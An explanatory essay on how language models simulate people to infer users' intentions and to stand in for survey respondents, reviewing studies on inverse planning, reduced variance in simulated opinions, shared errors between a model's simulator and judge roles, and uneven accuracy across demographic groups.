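# Shared Blind Spots When a Language Model Simulates Humans to Interpret Humans

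## How a model uses simulated people to interpret real ones

A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next. Companies train such models further to act as assistants, which have to work out what people want even though people seldom type everything they have in mind. A model can do this by simulation, predicting what people with various goals would write and then looking for the goal whose predictions best fit the message it received. Language models can also answer survey questions in the role of invented people, and researchers have compared those answers with real people's answers. These comparisons show how closely the simulated people match real ones, and may also show how far to trust the conclusions a model draws about a real person by simulating people.

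Suppose a user asks an assistant how to undo a change in a spreadsheet, gets four paragraphs back, and replies "just the shortcut". The user may be in a good mood and simply want a short answer. Or the four paragraphs may have been annoying, and the assistant should ask itself whether it missed the point earlier. The reply alone isn't enough to tell. It helps to know how often people write this way when they merely want brevity, and how often they do when they are irritated.

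### Forward and inverse models

Those two questions call for a forward model, which is a prediction of what a person will do given that person's goals and beliefs. The assistant needs the opposite, an inverse model, which runs from what the person did back to the goals and beliefs behind it. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, turns the first into the second:

P(goal | message) = P(message | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(message)

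The term on the left is the probability that the user has a certain goal, given the message. The prior, P(goal), is the probability of that goal before the message arrived. The likelihood, P(message | goal), is the probability that someone with that goal would send this message, and it comes from the forward model. The divisor adds up likelihood times prior over all the goals under consideration, so that the results sum to one.

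To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that 70 percent of users at this point in a conversation simply want brevity and 30 percent are annoyed, ignoring that a real user can be both. Suppose also that users who simply want brevity would write something as bare as "just the shortcut" 20 percent of the time, and annoyed users 40 percent of the time. The products are 0.14 and 0.12, so the message raises the probability of annoyance from 30 percent to 0.12 out of 0.26, or about 46 percent. A sensible assistant would give the shortcut without a long apology.

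### Inverse planning with a language model

Cognitive scientists have used this method, called inverse planning, for years to model theory of mind, the human ability to work out what others believe and want. Their models did well on small puzzles, but someone had to list every possible goal and action beforehand. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used a language model to do this instead, an approach they call LAIP.

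In the main test, a character walks between rooms in search of lunch. There are three restaurants, and the character must be in certain rooms to see whether each one is open. It starts where only the Chinese restaurant is in view, walks through Room 2 to Room 3, turns back, and eats Chinese food. In Room 3, it learns whether the Japanese restaurant is open. If that restaurant is closed, the walk makes much more sense for a character who wanted Japanese food and took Chinese as second best. A careless observer would conclude that it likes Chinese food best.

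LAIP first has the language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in this test) propose hypotheses about the character's tastes. The model wrote 20, including "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" and "chooses at random", and each started with the same probability. The model then simulates the character under each hypothesis in turn. It receives a description of what the character can see and where it can go, and estimates how likely each move would be if that hypothesis were true. After the character moves, the system looks up how probable each hypothesis had made that move and updates the 20 probabilities by Bayes' rule. The updated probabilities become the priors for the next move.

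When the Japanese restaurant was closed, LAIP assigned a final probability of 48.4 percent to the hypothesis that best fits the character's walk. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave that hypothesis 1.2 percent, down from an initial 5 percent. A single prompt with step-by-step reasoning produced 11.9 percent. When the restaurant was open and the character walked away from it anyway, LAIP correctly assigned the same hypothesis only 0.3 percent.

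That is a large gain, though the test was easy because the characters followed scripts. In a second study, with ten different walks, Gelpí and colleagues scored the system against an ideal Bayesian observer. This observer assumes that a diner takes the most efficient route to their favourite restaurant but makes a random move about 1 percent of the time. GPT-4o's results correlated with the observer's at 0.94. The procedure therefore works when people behave as the forward model predicts, but the study did not test it on human walkers, who might behave differently.

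A third study dropped the fixed list of actions. An office worker, Carol, tries to find out what a colleague, Alice, likes to eat from four scenes in which Alice picks a meal. In three of them, illness or a lack of choice keeps Alice from eating any of her favourite foods. LAIP still assigned a probability of 37.1 percent to Alice's true tastes, Thai and Indian food, compared with 4.7 percent for the direct method, which mostly concluded that Alice likes plain or comfort food. The result shows why it helps to consider what else a person would have done in the same situation. But Alice was also played by a language model, Google's Gemma 2, so the study used one model's simulation of a person to interpret another's.

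A wrong idea of people can enter LAIP through the likelihoods or the list of hypotheses. No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that was left off the list. Gelpí and colleagues themselves warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses or actions, which the procedure can then entrench.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes another system, which keeps four hypotheses at a time about what a person is thinking, written in ordinary sentences. The language model rates how likely the observed action is under each hypothesis, on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". When a few hypotheses have most of the total weight, the system draws a new set from the old one in proportion to the ratings, so poorly rated hypotheses tend to drop out. The method raised GPT-4o's score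 from 59.5 to 76.0 percent on one set of questions about what characters in a story believe. However, a true hypothesis that the model rates poorly early on can be dropped before later evidence supports it.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, give the language model a smaller role, having it write a formal description of the situation and the agent's possible goals while a separate program does the inference. Agreement with human judgments fell when the language model drew the conclusions itself. The forward model here is the explicit assumption that people act roughly efficiently towards their goals, so it is at least open to inspection.

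*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes the only one of these systems that interpreted live people. A person and a robot arm build a block structure together, each with a private picture of how it should look from their own side. For every picture the person might have, a language model predicts which blocks that person would place, and another call compares the predictions with what the person has done. The robot initially assigned a 25 percent probability to each of four pictures, and the average probability it gave the correct one rose after each of its two updates. Teams needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot didn't use this inference. The study had five participants, all graduate students, so it is only a promising pilot.

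### Silicon samples

All these systems depend on the forward model, but nobody can look up the right likelihoods for everyday conversation. No table records, for example, how often annoyed people write "just the shortcut". Something close to such a table exists for survey questions, because pollsters have asked thousands of real people and recorded who they were.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) introduced silicon sampling, in which a language model answers a survey as a population of simulated respondents. The researchers start with a real participant in a survey such as the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic study of voters. They turn the participant's recorded traits, such as age, race, party and church attendance, into a short first-person description called the persona prompt. They then add a survey question or an unfinished sentence,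 and the model supplies the answer. The model chooses its words partly at random, so a single answer tells researchers little. They therefore collect answers from many personas, or several from the same one, and compare the distribution with that of the human participants' answers.

For votes, they used the probability that the model would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with the Republican's name as a shortcut, counting anything above one half as a Republican vote.

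The model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its results are dated, but they are the reason the method caught on. GPT-3's personas voted for Mitt Romney in 2012 at a rate of 39.1 percent, compared with 40.4 percent among the ANES participants. For Donald Trump, the rates were 43.2 percent compared with 47.7 percent in 2016, and 47.2 percent compared with 41.2 percent in 2020. The individual personas' votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three elections (using the tetrachoric correlation, which measures the association between two-way choices). The exception was people who lean to neither party, for whom the correlation in 2020 was 0.02 and GPT-3 matched 53 percent of votes, barely better than chance.

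In terms of Bayes' rule, a silicon sample is a forward model that uses a person's background, instead of a goal, to predict the probability of an answer. Argyle and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from answers to background, with humans making the guesses. They had GPT-3's personas list four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and asked 2,873 people to guess the party of whoever wrote each list. The guesses were right 52.2 percent of the time for GPT-3's lists and 59.5 percent for lists by real people, where chance would give 33. GPT-3's lists conveyed much of the information about their supposed writers' party, but a little less than the real lists did.

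Simulated surveys are of limited help in interpreting the user who wrote "just the shortcut". *Out of One, Many* makes a claim about groups and says that it does not extend to specific individuals. A persona prompt also gives demographic facts and past answers, while the assistant is trying to infer a mood or a purpose. Still, a survey lets researchers compare the model's picture of people with real answers. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) re-ran classic experiments on simulated samples, partly to find "consistent distortions" in how a model simulates a given behaviour. Errors found this way are some reason to distrust the model's picture of people on questions nobody can check.

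### Three roles and a shared blind spot

The same model can serve as a simulator, an interpreter, and a judge. The simulator generates simulated people for a survey, for a list of likelihoods, or as practice partners for an assistant in training. The interpreter tries to understand a real user, and the judge evaluates that interpretation or the reply based on it.

In the spreadsheet example, suppose the model slightly misjudges people who want brevity. In its simulations they nearly always say "please", so it gives them a 5 percent chance of writing the bare "just the shortcut", when the true figure is 20 percent. With everything else unchanged, Bayes' rule then gives a 77 percent probability of annoyance instead of 46 percent, and the assistant apologises at length to someone who was content and in a hurry. If a developer asks the same model to judge the exchange, the judge finds the apology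 appropriate because it also expects contented people to say "please". Both the assistant and the judge reasoned validly from the same wrong expectation.

The mistake about "please" is a shared error, meaning the part of an error that several models, or several roles played by one model, have in common. It becomes a shared blind spot when a check misses it because the checker makes the same mistake. An error can therefore be a blind spot for one check but not for another. If the user writes back "not annoyed, just on my phone", that reply reveals the error, because the user's knowledge of their own mood doesn't come from the model.

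The robot system has both kinds of check. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, predicts what the human would do and also rates how well the human's moves fit the prediction. If its predictions about how people stack blocks are odd, its ratings probably won't reveal the problem. A separate, ordinary program checks every block the robot is about to place and rejects any that would overlap another block or hang in the air. That program doesn't share the language model's mistakes, but it doesn't check whether the model is right about what the human wants. LAIP similarly does the arithmetic of Bayes' rule outside the language model, which helped some of the smaller models a good deal but can't correct wrong likelihoods.

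Simulating more people doesn't help much if they all come from one model. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), a study of 34 models on a word-fluency task, points out that such people "share the same foundational knowledge", which may be one reason they vary too little.

### When no simulation is visible

In LAIP and related methods, interpretation depends on simulation by design. The likelihoods go into the formula, so if they are wrong, the conclusion is usually wrong too. When an ordinary assistant reads "just the shortcut" and answers, it may not be imagining any users.

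Developers want models to interpret people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave, and said that models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer. A model can meet this aim with or without simulating people.

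When a model interprets real people directly, its readings may repeat the errors in its simulated people. This hypothesis is plausible because the same network, trained on the same text, produces both. The restaurant test gives a reason for caution, though. GPT-4o estimated what a lover of Japanese food would do at each move, and a formula combined those estimates to reach the right conclusion. When asked for the conclusion directly, GPT-4o missed it. Its direct answer did not reflect the information in its estimates, so it might not reflect errors in that information either.

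Researchers could test whether a model uses its simulations of people to interpret real ones. They could measure where one model's simulations of a set of real people go wrong, then check whether its direct readings of the same people go wrong in the same direction. Even a match might only mean that some people are hard to predict by any method. A stronger test would be to correct the simulations, for instance by further training on real answers, and see whether the direct readings improve without any training of their own.

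## Simulated people vary too little

A silicon sample can get the average answer wrong, for example by showing 70 percent support for a policy that only 50 percent of the population supports. It can also get the average right but show too much agreement within each group, or too large or too small a difference between groups. Comparing averages will reveal a wrong average, but errors in spread are easy to miss. These errors in spread matter to an assistant because it has to judge how likely a particular person is to write a particular message.

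### What a correct average can hide

Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. When a population consists of groups, the law of total variance splits the variance into two parts:

Var(answer) = E[Var(answer | group)] + Var(E[answer | group])

E stands for an average. The first part is the variance within groups, or how much people differ from others in their group. The second is the variance between groups, or how much the groups' averages differ. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a group in which a share p answers "yes" has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is greatest when opinion splits evenly.

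Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other support a policy. The variance within each group is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, and the total is 0.25. Suppose a model then simulates both groups and produces support of 95 and 5 percent. The overall average is still 50 percent and the total variance is still 0.25, but the variance within groups has fallen to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the variance between groups has risen to 0.45² = 0.2025. Someone's group therefore predicts their opinion almost perfectly in the simulation, but only slightly better than chance in reality.

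On a yes/no question, the overall share of "yes" answers determines the total variance, so the total was bound to match. Checking the total after the average therefore adds no information. On scales with more than two options, the averages can match while the total variances differ.

Homogenization means that simulated people give the majority answer too often, so minority answers become rarer or disappear. Flattened variance means that simulated answers to a question are less spread out than real ones. The invented model homogenizes both groups without reducing the total variance.

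Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar pattern in real data. They built 14,000 personas, each from one participant in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 attributes, including country, age, schooling and how much each of 21 personal values mattered to the participant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The researchers used regression, a standard method for predicting one quantity from others, to estimate how much of the variation in the answers the persona could explain. The explained part corresponds roughly to the variance between groups, and the rest to the variance within them. The table shows both as a share of the variance in real people's answers, averaged over the questions.

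| Source of the answers | Explained by the persona | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The total variation in Gemini's answers is only 13 percent too low, but the persona explains about three times as much variation in them as in real people's answers. On six questions, Gemini's answers varied more than the real ones. One of these asked whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, and the persona alone produced more variation on it than all the real answers contained. The missing variation is disagreement among simulated people who fit the same description.

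Some of the disagreement among real people is noise from misreading questions or answering carelessly, which a simulation doesn't have to copy. But the gap remained even when Suchecki and Florès assumed that half of the variation in human answers was unreliable. Asking the model the same questions again also added little variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as each of 1,000 personas, the variance between runs was only 12 percent of the variance left over in real people.

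### How much spread goes missing

The loss was far larger in a study of Singapore. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer as 2,012 participants in the World Values Survey, using 14 demographic facts about each. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 were about how justifiable acts such as tax evasion and divorce are. In slow sampling, the usual method, the model receives the questions in small batches and starts afresh with each batch. Fast sampling puts the whole questionnaire into one prompt. The researchers simulated every participant 30 times with each method.

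The simulated averages were off by a moderate amount, about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The simulated answers varied too little on all 27 questions. On average, their standard deviation was 24 percent of the real one with slow sampling and 23 percent with fast sampling. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so 24 percent of the real standard deviation is only about 6 percent of the real variance.

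On eight questions, nearly all 60,360 simulated interviews produced the same answer. For example, every simulated Singaporean answered that benefit fraud is never justifiable, while the real answers averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.2. GPT-5.4's answers varied more on homosexuality, which Lam and colleagues consider the one moral issue on which the model portrays Singaporeans as divided. Slow sampling kept 70 percent of the standard deviation on that question. The model's answers may vary mainly on topics that its training data presents as controversial.

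In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) tested whether simulated opinions also narrow within small groups. They took two questions from the 2020 ANES voter survey, on abortion and on unauthorized immigrants, and sorted 6,475 participants into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion. They then had GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer as a member of each subgroup, and recorded the probability each model assigned to every option.

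On abortion, more than 95 percent of people gave the same answer in 40 percent of the real subgroups, compared with 80 percent of the subgroups simulated by GPT-4 and the largest Llama. By this measure, answers from the two smaller Llamas varied about as much as real people's. On immigration, the figure was 30 percent for real subgroups and close to 100 percent for every model except the smallest Llama. The comparison probably makes the models look more realistic than they are, because subgroups averaged only about 16 participants. Many must have been tiny, and a subgroup with one member is always unanimous.

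Li and colleagues also found that the combined answers of simulated subgroups don't match those of the simulated group as a whole. When the persona specified only sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly chose the answer that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When it also included a religion, GPT-4 mostly chose to allow abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger. In a real survey, dividing the participants more finely can't change their overall opinion. Adding detail to a persona therefore doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

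This problem predates these models. According to Li and colleagues, Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that simulated opinions could resemble the ANES averages while varying too little. Estimates of how people's traits relate to their opinions also differed from the ANES estimates, and sometimes had the opposite sign.

Professional philosophers are a harder test because they disagree on most things and state their positions in public. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the profiles of 277 philosophers, including specialisms and where they took their doctorates, and asked 100 philosophical questions. The average variance per question was 1.4 to 2.4 times lower than among the real philosophers. That range is uncertain, partly because 81 percent of the possible human answers were missing, as philosophers often skip questions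 outside their field. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so two simulated philosophers with identical profiles could never disagree.

The models also exaggerated the link between philosophers' specialisms and their opinions. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the simulations, the gap averaged 69 points. But some strong links are real. In the survey, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, 61 points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1's simulations also showed a strong link.

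### Opinions that fit together too well

If the persona largely determines each answer, it also links answers on unrelated subjects. Two simulated people who differ in religion and education may then disagree on guns, taxes and schools all at once, while real people's opinions are less predictable. Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how much one opinion limits what a person's other opinions are likely to be.

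*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, on 52 questions. One measure was the share of variation captured by the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of all the answers that captures as much of the variation as possible. If everybody's opinions lined up from left to right, this component would capture nearly all of the variation.

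The simulated people showed substantially more constraint than the real ones. Their answers overemphasised the main axis and lacked some of the smaller patterns that cut across it. Controlling for persona traits reduced constraint far more for the models than for people, so the demographic description seems to link the simulated opinions.

Other studies also suggest that simulated people vary too little. Suchecki and Florès estimated that real people's answers to their 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and the models' answers along about five. Shi and Haupt found that the six largest components captured 22 percent of the variation among the real philosophers and 28 to 34 percent among the simulated ones.

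In Singapore, though, simulated opinions on immigration were less closely connected than the real ones, and only those on morality were slightly more closely connected. Homogenization may explain some of this, because you can't infer much about people's other opinions from an answer that nearly everyone gives.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends treating correlations that are stronger and tidier than those in the human data as a failure, even though they can look like a sign of quality. That seems right for this purpose, since an interpreter that expected such correlations would infer too much about someone's other views from one remark.

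### Why a model might favour the likeliest answer

Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for being right, and that the best way to be right about a stranger is to name the most common opinion. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of people who hold each opinion, with p₁ the largest, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gives each answer. The chance that the model matches a randomly chosen person is the sum of the products pᵢ × qᵢ. This sum can't exceed p₁, because no pᵢ is larger than p₁ and the q's add up to one. The model reaches p₁ by always giving the most common answer. In a group that splits 60 to 40, a model that answers in those proportions matches 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always gives the majority answer matches 60 percent.

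This rule can distort the differences between groups in either direction. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support something, the rule produces 100 and 0, which widens the gap. If the figures are 70 and 55 percent, it produces 100 for both, and a real difference disappears. This may partly explain why the models in *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. It would also fit the near-universal answers that *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes.

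However, the proof depends on what training rewards. In the first stage of training, on text prediction, a model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The model minimizes its average penalty by reporting the true proportions. If opinion splits 60 to 40, a model that assigns 60 and 40 percent incurs an average penalty of about 0.67, while one that assigns 95 and 5 percent incurs about 1.23. Predicting text well should therefore preserve disagreement, to the extent that the text reflects how people really disagree.

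The second stage of training, which turns the model into a helpful and harmless assistant, is a more plausible cause. It often relies on people's judgments of which reply is better, so it can reward a model for settling on one good answer. Suchecki and Florès cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's output much less diverse than training on example replies does. They add that this finding doesn't prove that such feedback training caused the lack of variety in their own study.

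Shi and Haupt observed such a change directly, though only in one small model. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 3.1 on pairs of answers, marking a philosopher's real position as better and its opposite as worse. The variance per question fell from 0.042 to 0.028. After training, every simulated philosopher gave the same answer on 15 questions, although the overall pattern of correlations moved closer to the human one. The training taught philosophical positions rather than helpfulness, but like helpfulness training, it compared better answers with worse ones.

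Removing some of the safety training has had mixed results. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppressed the internal signal that makes models refuse requests in three models. Simulated answers became slightly more varied with OpenAI's gpt-oss, less varied with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and much less varied with Google's Gemma 3. Suppressing the signal removes refusals but probably leaves most other effects of the second stage in place, so the experiment can't rule out that stage as a cause of the low variation.

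The way researchers ask a question may also affect how much simulated answers vary. In market research that Suchecki and Florès describe, Maier and colleagues (2025) let models reply in free text about products, then converted each reply into a distribution over the points of a rating scale. The resulting distributions were realistic across 57 product surveys, so models may be able to give more varied answers than they do when they choose a single option. But a realistic overall distribution can still hide exaggerated differences between groups, as it did in the example of 95 and 5 percent.

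### Ordinary predictors lose spread too

Some of the compression comes from predicting averages and would occur without a language model. Suppose a statistician knows only which of the two groups each person belongs to, and predicts everyone's answer by the group's average, 0.6 or 0.4. Both averages are correct, but the predictions don't vary within a group, so the only variance left is the 0.01 between groups. In general, a perfect predictor of averages keeps only the part of the variance that its information explains. In the European data, the persona explains about 19 percent of the variance in real answers, so such a predictor's answers would have about 19 percent of the real variance, or 44 percent of the real standard deviation.

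Ku and colleagues measured this effect in a Taiwanese election survey. Each system received a participant's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The comparison methods included two ordinary statistical models trained on other participants. One was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the other was a regression that used only demographic details.

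The random forest's predictions had 72 percent of the real standard deviation, and the regression's had only 38 percent. The three language models ranged from 67 to 85 percent, and two of them had more spread than the random forest. But the most accurate language model got 52 percent of the answers exactly right, compared with 58 percent for the random forest and 47 percent for always choosing the most common answer. The language models' prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each question, which helped somewhat with the spread.

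Low spread alone, then, isn't evidence of a defect specific to language models. But a perfect predictor of averages would lose only the disagreement within groups and would still get the differences between groups right. The models that Suchecki and Florès tested lost most of the disagreement within groups and also more than doubled the variation due to the persona. General compression can't explain that increase, but giving too much weight to the persona description or favoring the most common answer could.

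The lost spread is simple to restore if the probabilities are right. If 60 percent of a group says "yes", a program given that figure can draw each simulated answer at random with that probability, which returns the variance within the group to 0.24. Silicon sampling is supposed to do this. But Li and colleagues examined the probabilities themselves and found many of them already too lopsided, so drawing more answers would only have reproduced the error.

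### Correct effects from the wrong distribution

Models can still be good at predicting how people react to something. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. In such an experiment, one randomly chosen group might read a persuasive message while another doesn't, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. GPT-4 simulated both groups' answers, and the researchers used the difference between the simulated averages as the predicted effect. Many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't have memorized those results.

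*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. This is strong evidence that a model contains real information about what influences people, at least on average and among Americans.

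However, this success is in predicting contrasts, and it is little evidence that the model predicts levels accurately. A level is the share of one group that gives an answer, and a contrast is the difference in that share between two groups. Suppose a message raises real support for a policy from 50 to 56 percent, and the model predicts a rise from 90 to 96 percent. The predicted effect is right because the same 40-point error appears in both conditions and cancels out. But the simulated people are nearly unanimous, while the real people are split almost evenly. Correlation is an even weaker test, because it would stay the same if the model doubled the size of every effect.

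An average effect also doesn't show who changed their mind. If a message raises average agreement by five points on a scale from 0 to 100, everyone may have moved by five points, or one person in ten may have moved by 50. A model can predict the five-point rise without predicting which of these happened.

Studies of digital twins, simulations built from detailed data about specific people, suggest that this gap is real. Suchecki and Florès report that Peng and colleagues (2026) compared twins with their human counterparts in 19 studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged about 0.2, and the twins varied less than the people did. S. Wang and colleagues (2026) separately found that twins reproduced the average effects but gave little information about which individuals would differ from the average.

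## Some groups are simulated worse than others

Demographic skew means that a simulation is less accurate for some groups than for others, or that it misstates how the groups differ. An assistant with this fault could interpret most people well but keep misreading one group, and the errors would barely lower its average accuracy on a test.

### The Pew study

On 30 September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a test of how well digital twins, simulated survey respondents that each answer from a profile, duplicated the results of high-quality opinion polls. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a separate chapter, Smith reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made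 some answers look nearly universal.

Exaggeration can itself make the errors unequal. Suppose that 40 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats support a policy, and the model returns 10 and 90 percent. It has doubled the gap between the parties, but its error is 30 points for Republicans and only 10 for Democrats. More Republicans than Democrats disagree with their party's majority in this example, so a caricature of the party misses more of them.

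Some of the extra error for small groups may come from the human survey. In a poll of 1,000 adults that includes 120 Black participants, the figure for Black adults has a standard error of up to 4.6 points from sampling alone, compared with 1.6 for the whole sample. Even a perfect simulation would look less accurate for Black adults than for the whole sample. But Republicans make up a large part of any American sample, so sampling error can't explain much of the error for them.

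Another possible cause is the set of opinions a model expresses by default. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models trained on human feedback most closely match wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans. If a persona prompt moves the model only partway from these defaults toward a person's views, the model will be least accurate for people whose views are furthest from the defaults. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is part of a large study of digital twins whose results partly fit this explanation. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, but also for people with moderate politics.

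Ratto found a similar pattern with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They also did worse than a crude rule that gives every group the survey's overall average answer. This rule is hard to beat when groups differ little. If two groups are at 55 and 45 percent, the rule gives 50 for both and is off by 5 points each time. A model that predicts 65 and 35 correctly identifies the more favourable group but is off by 10 points each time.

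### Verasight's tests

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has published several tests of simulated respondents. It has a commercial reason to want the simulations to fail, and Pew also runs a human panel and believes in talking to the public. But Verasight published its prompt and its error on every question, and its researchers tried to build the strongest system they could.

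In Verasight's first attempt, GPT-4o-mini received a paragraph about each of 1,500 real participants and predicted their answers. The simulated approval rating for President Trump was off by about four points, hardly worse than an ordinary poll. But the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. The model also predicted that about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. The overall rating was still close because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out.

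*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes a much more elaborate system called THESEUS. It starts with 1,000 adult citizens from American census data, so each simulated person has a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and place of residence. Because the census doesn't ask about politics, the researchers trained statistical models on about 15,000 real survey participants to predict party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits, then used the models to assign these traits to each simulated person. These are digital twins in a looser sense than usual, because no real person reported the full combination of facts in a profile.

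GPT-5.4 then read each profile, reasoned about it, and gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions. The researchers weighted the results as they would in an ordinary poll and compared them with the real participants' answers.

The average error was 6.6 percentage points per answer option. It was only 1.8 points for voting intention in the congressional elections and 2.1 points for Trump's approval, close to what another poll of 1,000 people would give. It rose to 11.0 points on a choice between taxes and social spending and to 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strike in Venezuela, which happened after GPT-5.4's training. When the researchers sorted the answers by party, the errors were larger still:

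| Group | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

Simulated Democrats and Republicans didn't lean far enough to the left and right respectively, so both parties were too close to an even split. Independents were probably affected least because many of them are already near the middle. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so chance can't be the main cause.

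Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points to the statistical models that assigned the political traits, and the other 3.0 to the language model. They measured how far the assigned traits were from the real distributions and subtracted that number from the total. This division is rough, because an error in someone's assigned party may not produce an equally large error in their answers. Still, it shows that demographic skew can enter a simulation before the language model answers any questions.

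In November 2026, the same three researchers tested a new version on an outcome that could not have been in any model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races, using 1,000 personas per state and voting probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

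Across the 14 races, the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 for the polls. The simulation picked 9 of the winners and the polls picked 10. Both were too favourable to Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8.

The average squared error equals the square of the average lean plus the variance around it. Without the lean, the typical error is about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. So roughly two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans, and the rest from its larger errors on individual states. The comparison covers only fourteen races, in a year when the polls also did badly, so it is weak evidence of how the two methods would rank in another election.

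Differences between the simulated groups correlated at 0.79 with those in the CNN Voter Poll, so the model mostly reproduced which groups leaned which way, but it made the differences too small. It erred most about young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 had trouble with the same kind of independents when Argyle and colleagues simulated the 2020 vote, which suggests that people without a firm party attachment are hard to simulate from a political profile, even with a far better model.

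### Exaggerated in one test, shrunk in the other

Pew and Verasight both tested simulated Americans in 2026. Pew found that the simulations overstated differences between groups, while Verasight found that they understated them. The results probably differ partly because the teams built their simulated people differently.

THESEUS predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, each based on demographic and geographic facts. Suppose that, given these facts, someone is equally likely to be a Democrat or not, and equally likely to have voted for Kamala Harris or not. Among real people, being a Democrat and voting for Harris nearly always go together. If the system draws them separately, half of its Democrats in this category will have voted for someone else. The language model then has to answer as a Democrat who voted for Trump and is perhaps conservative, so a middling answer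 is reasonable.

This can shrink the gap between parties without changing the national average. Suppose 90 percent of real Democrats and 10 percent of real Republicans support a policy, the parties are equally large, and 30 percent of each party's simulated members have traits that make them answer like the other party. Support is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66 percent among simulated Democrats and 34 percent among simulated Republicans. The gap falls from 80 points to 32, while national support stays at 50 percent.

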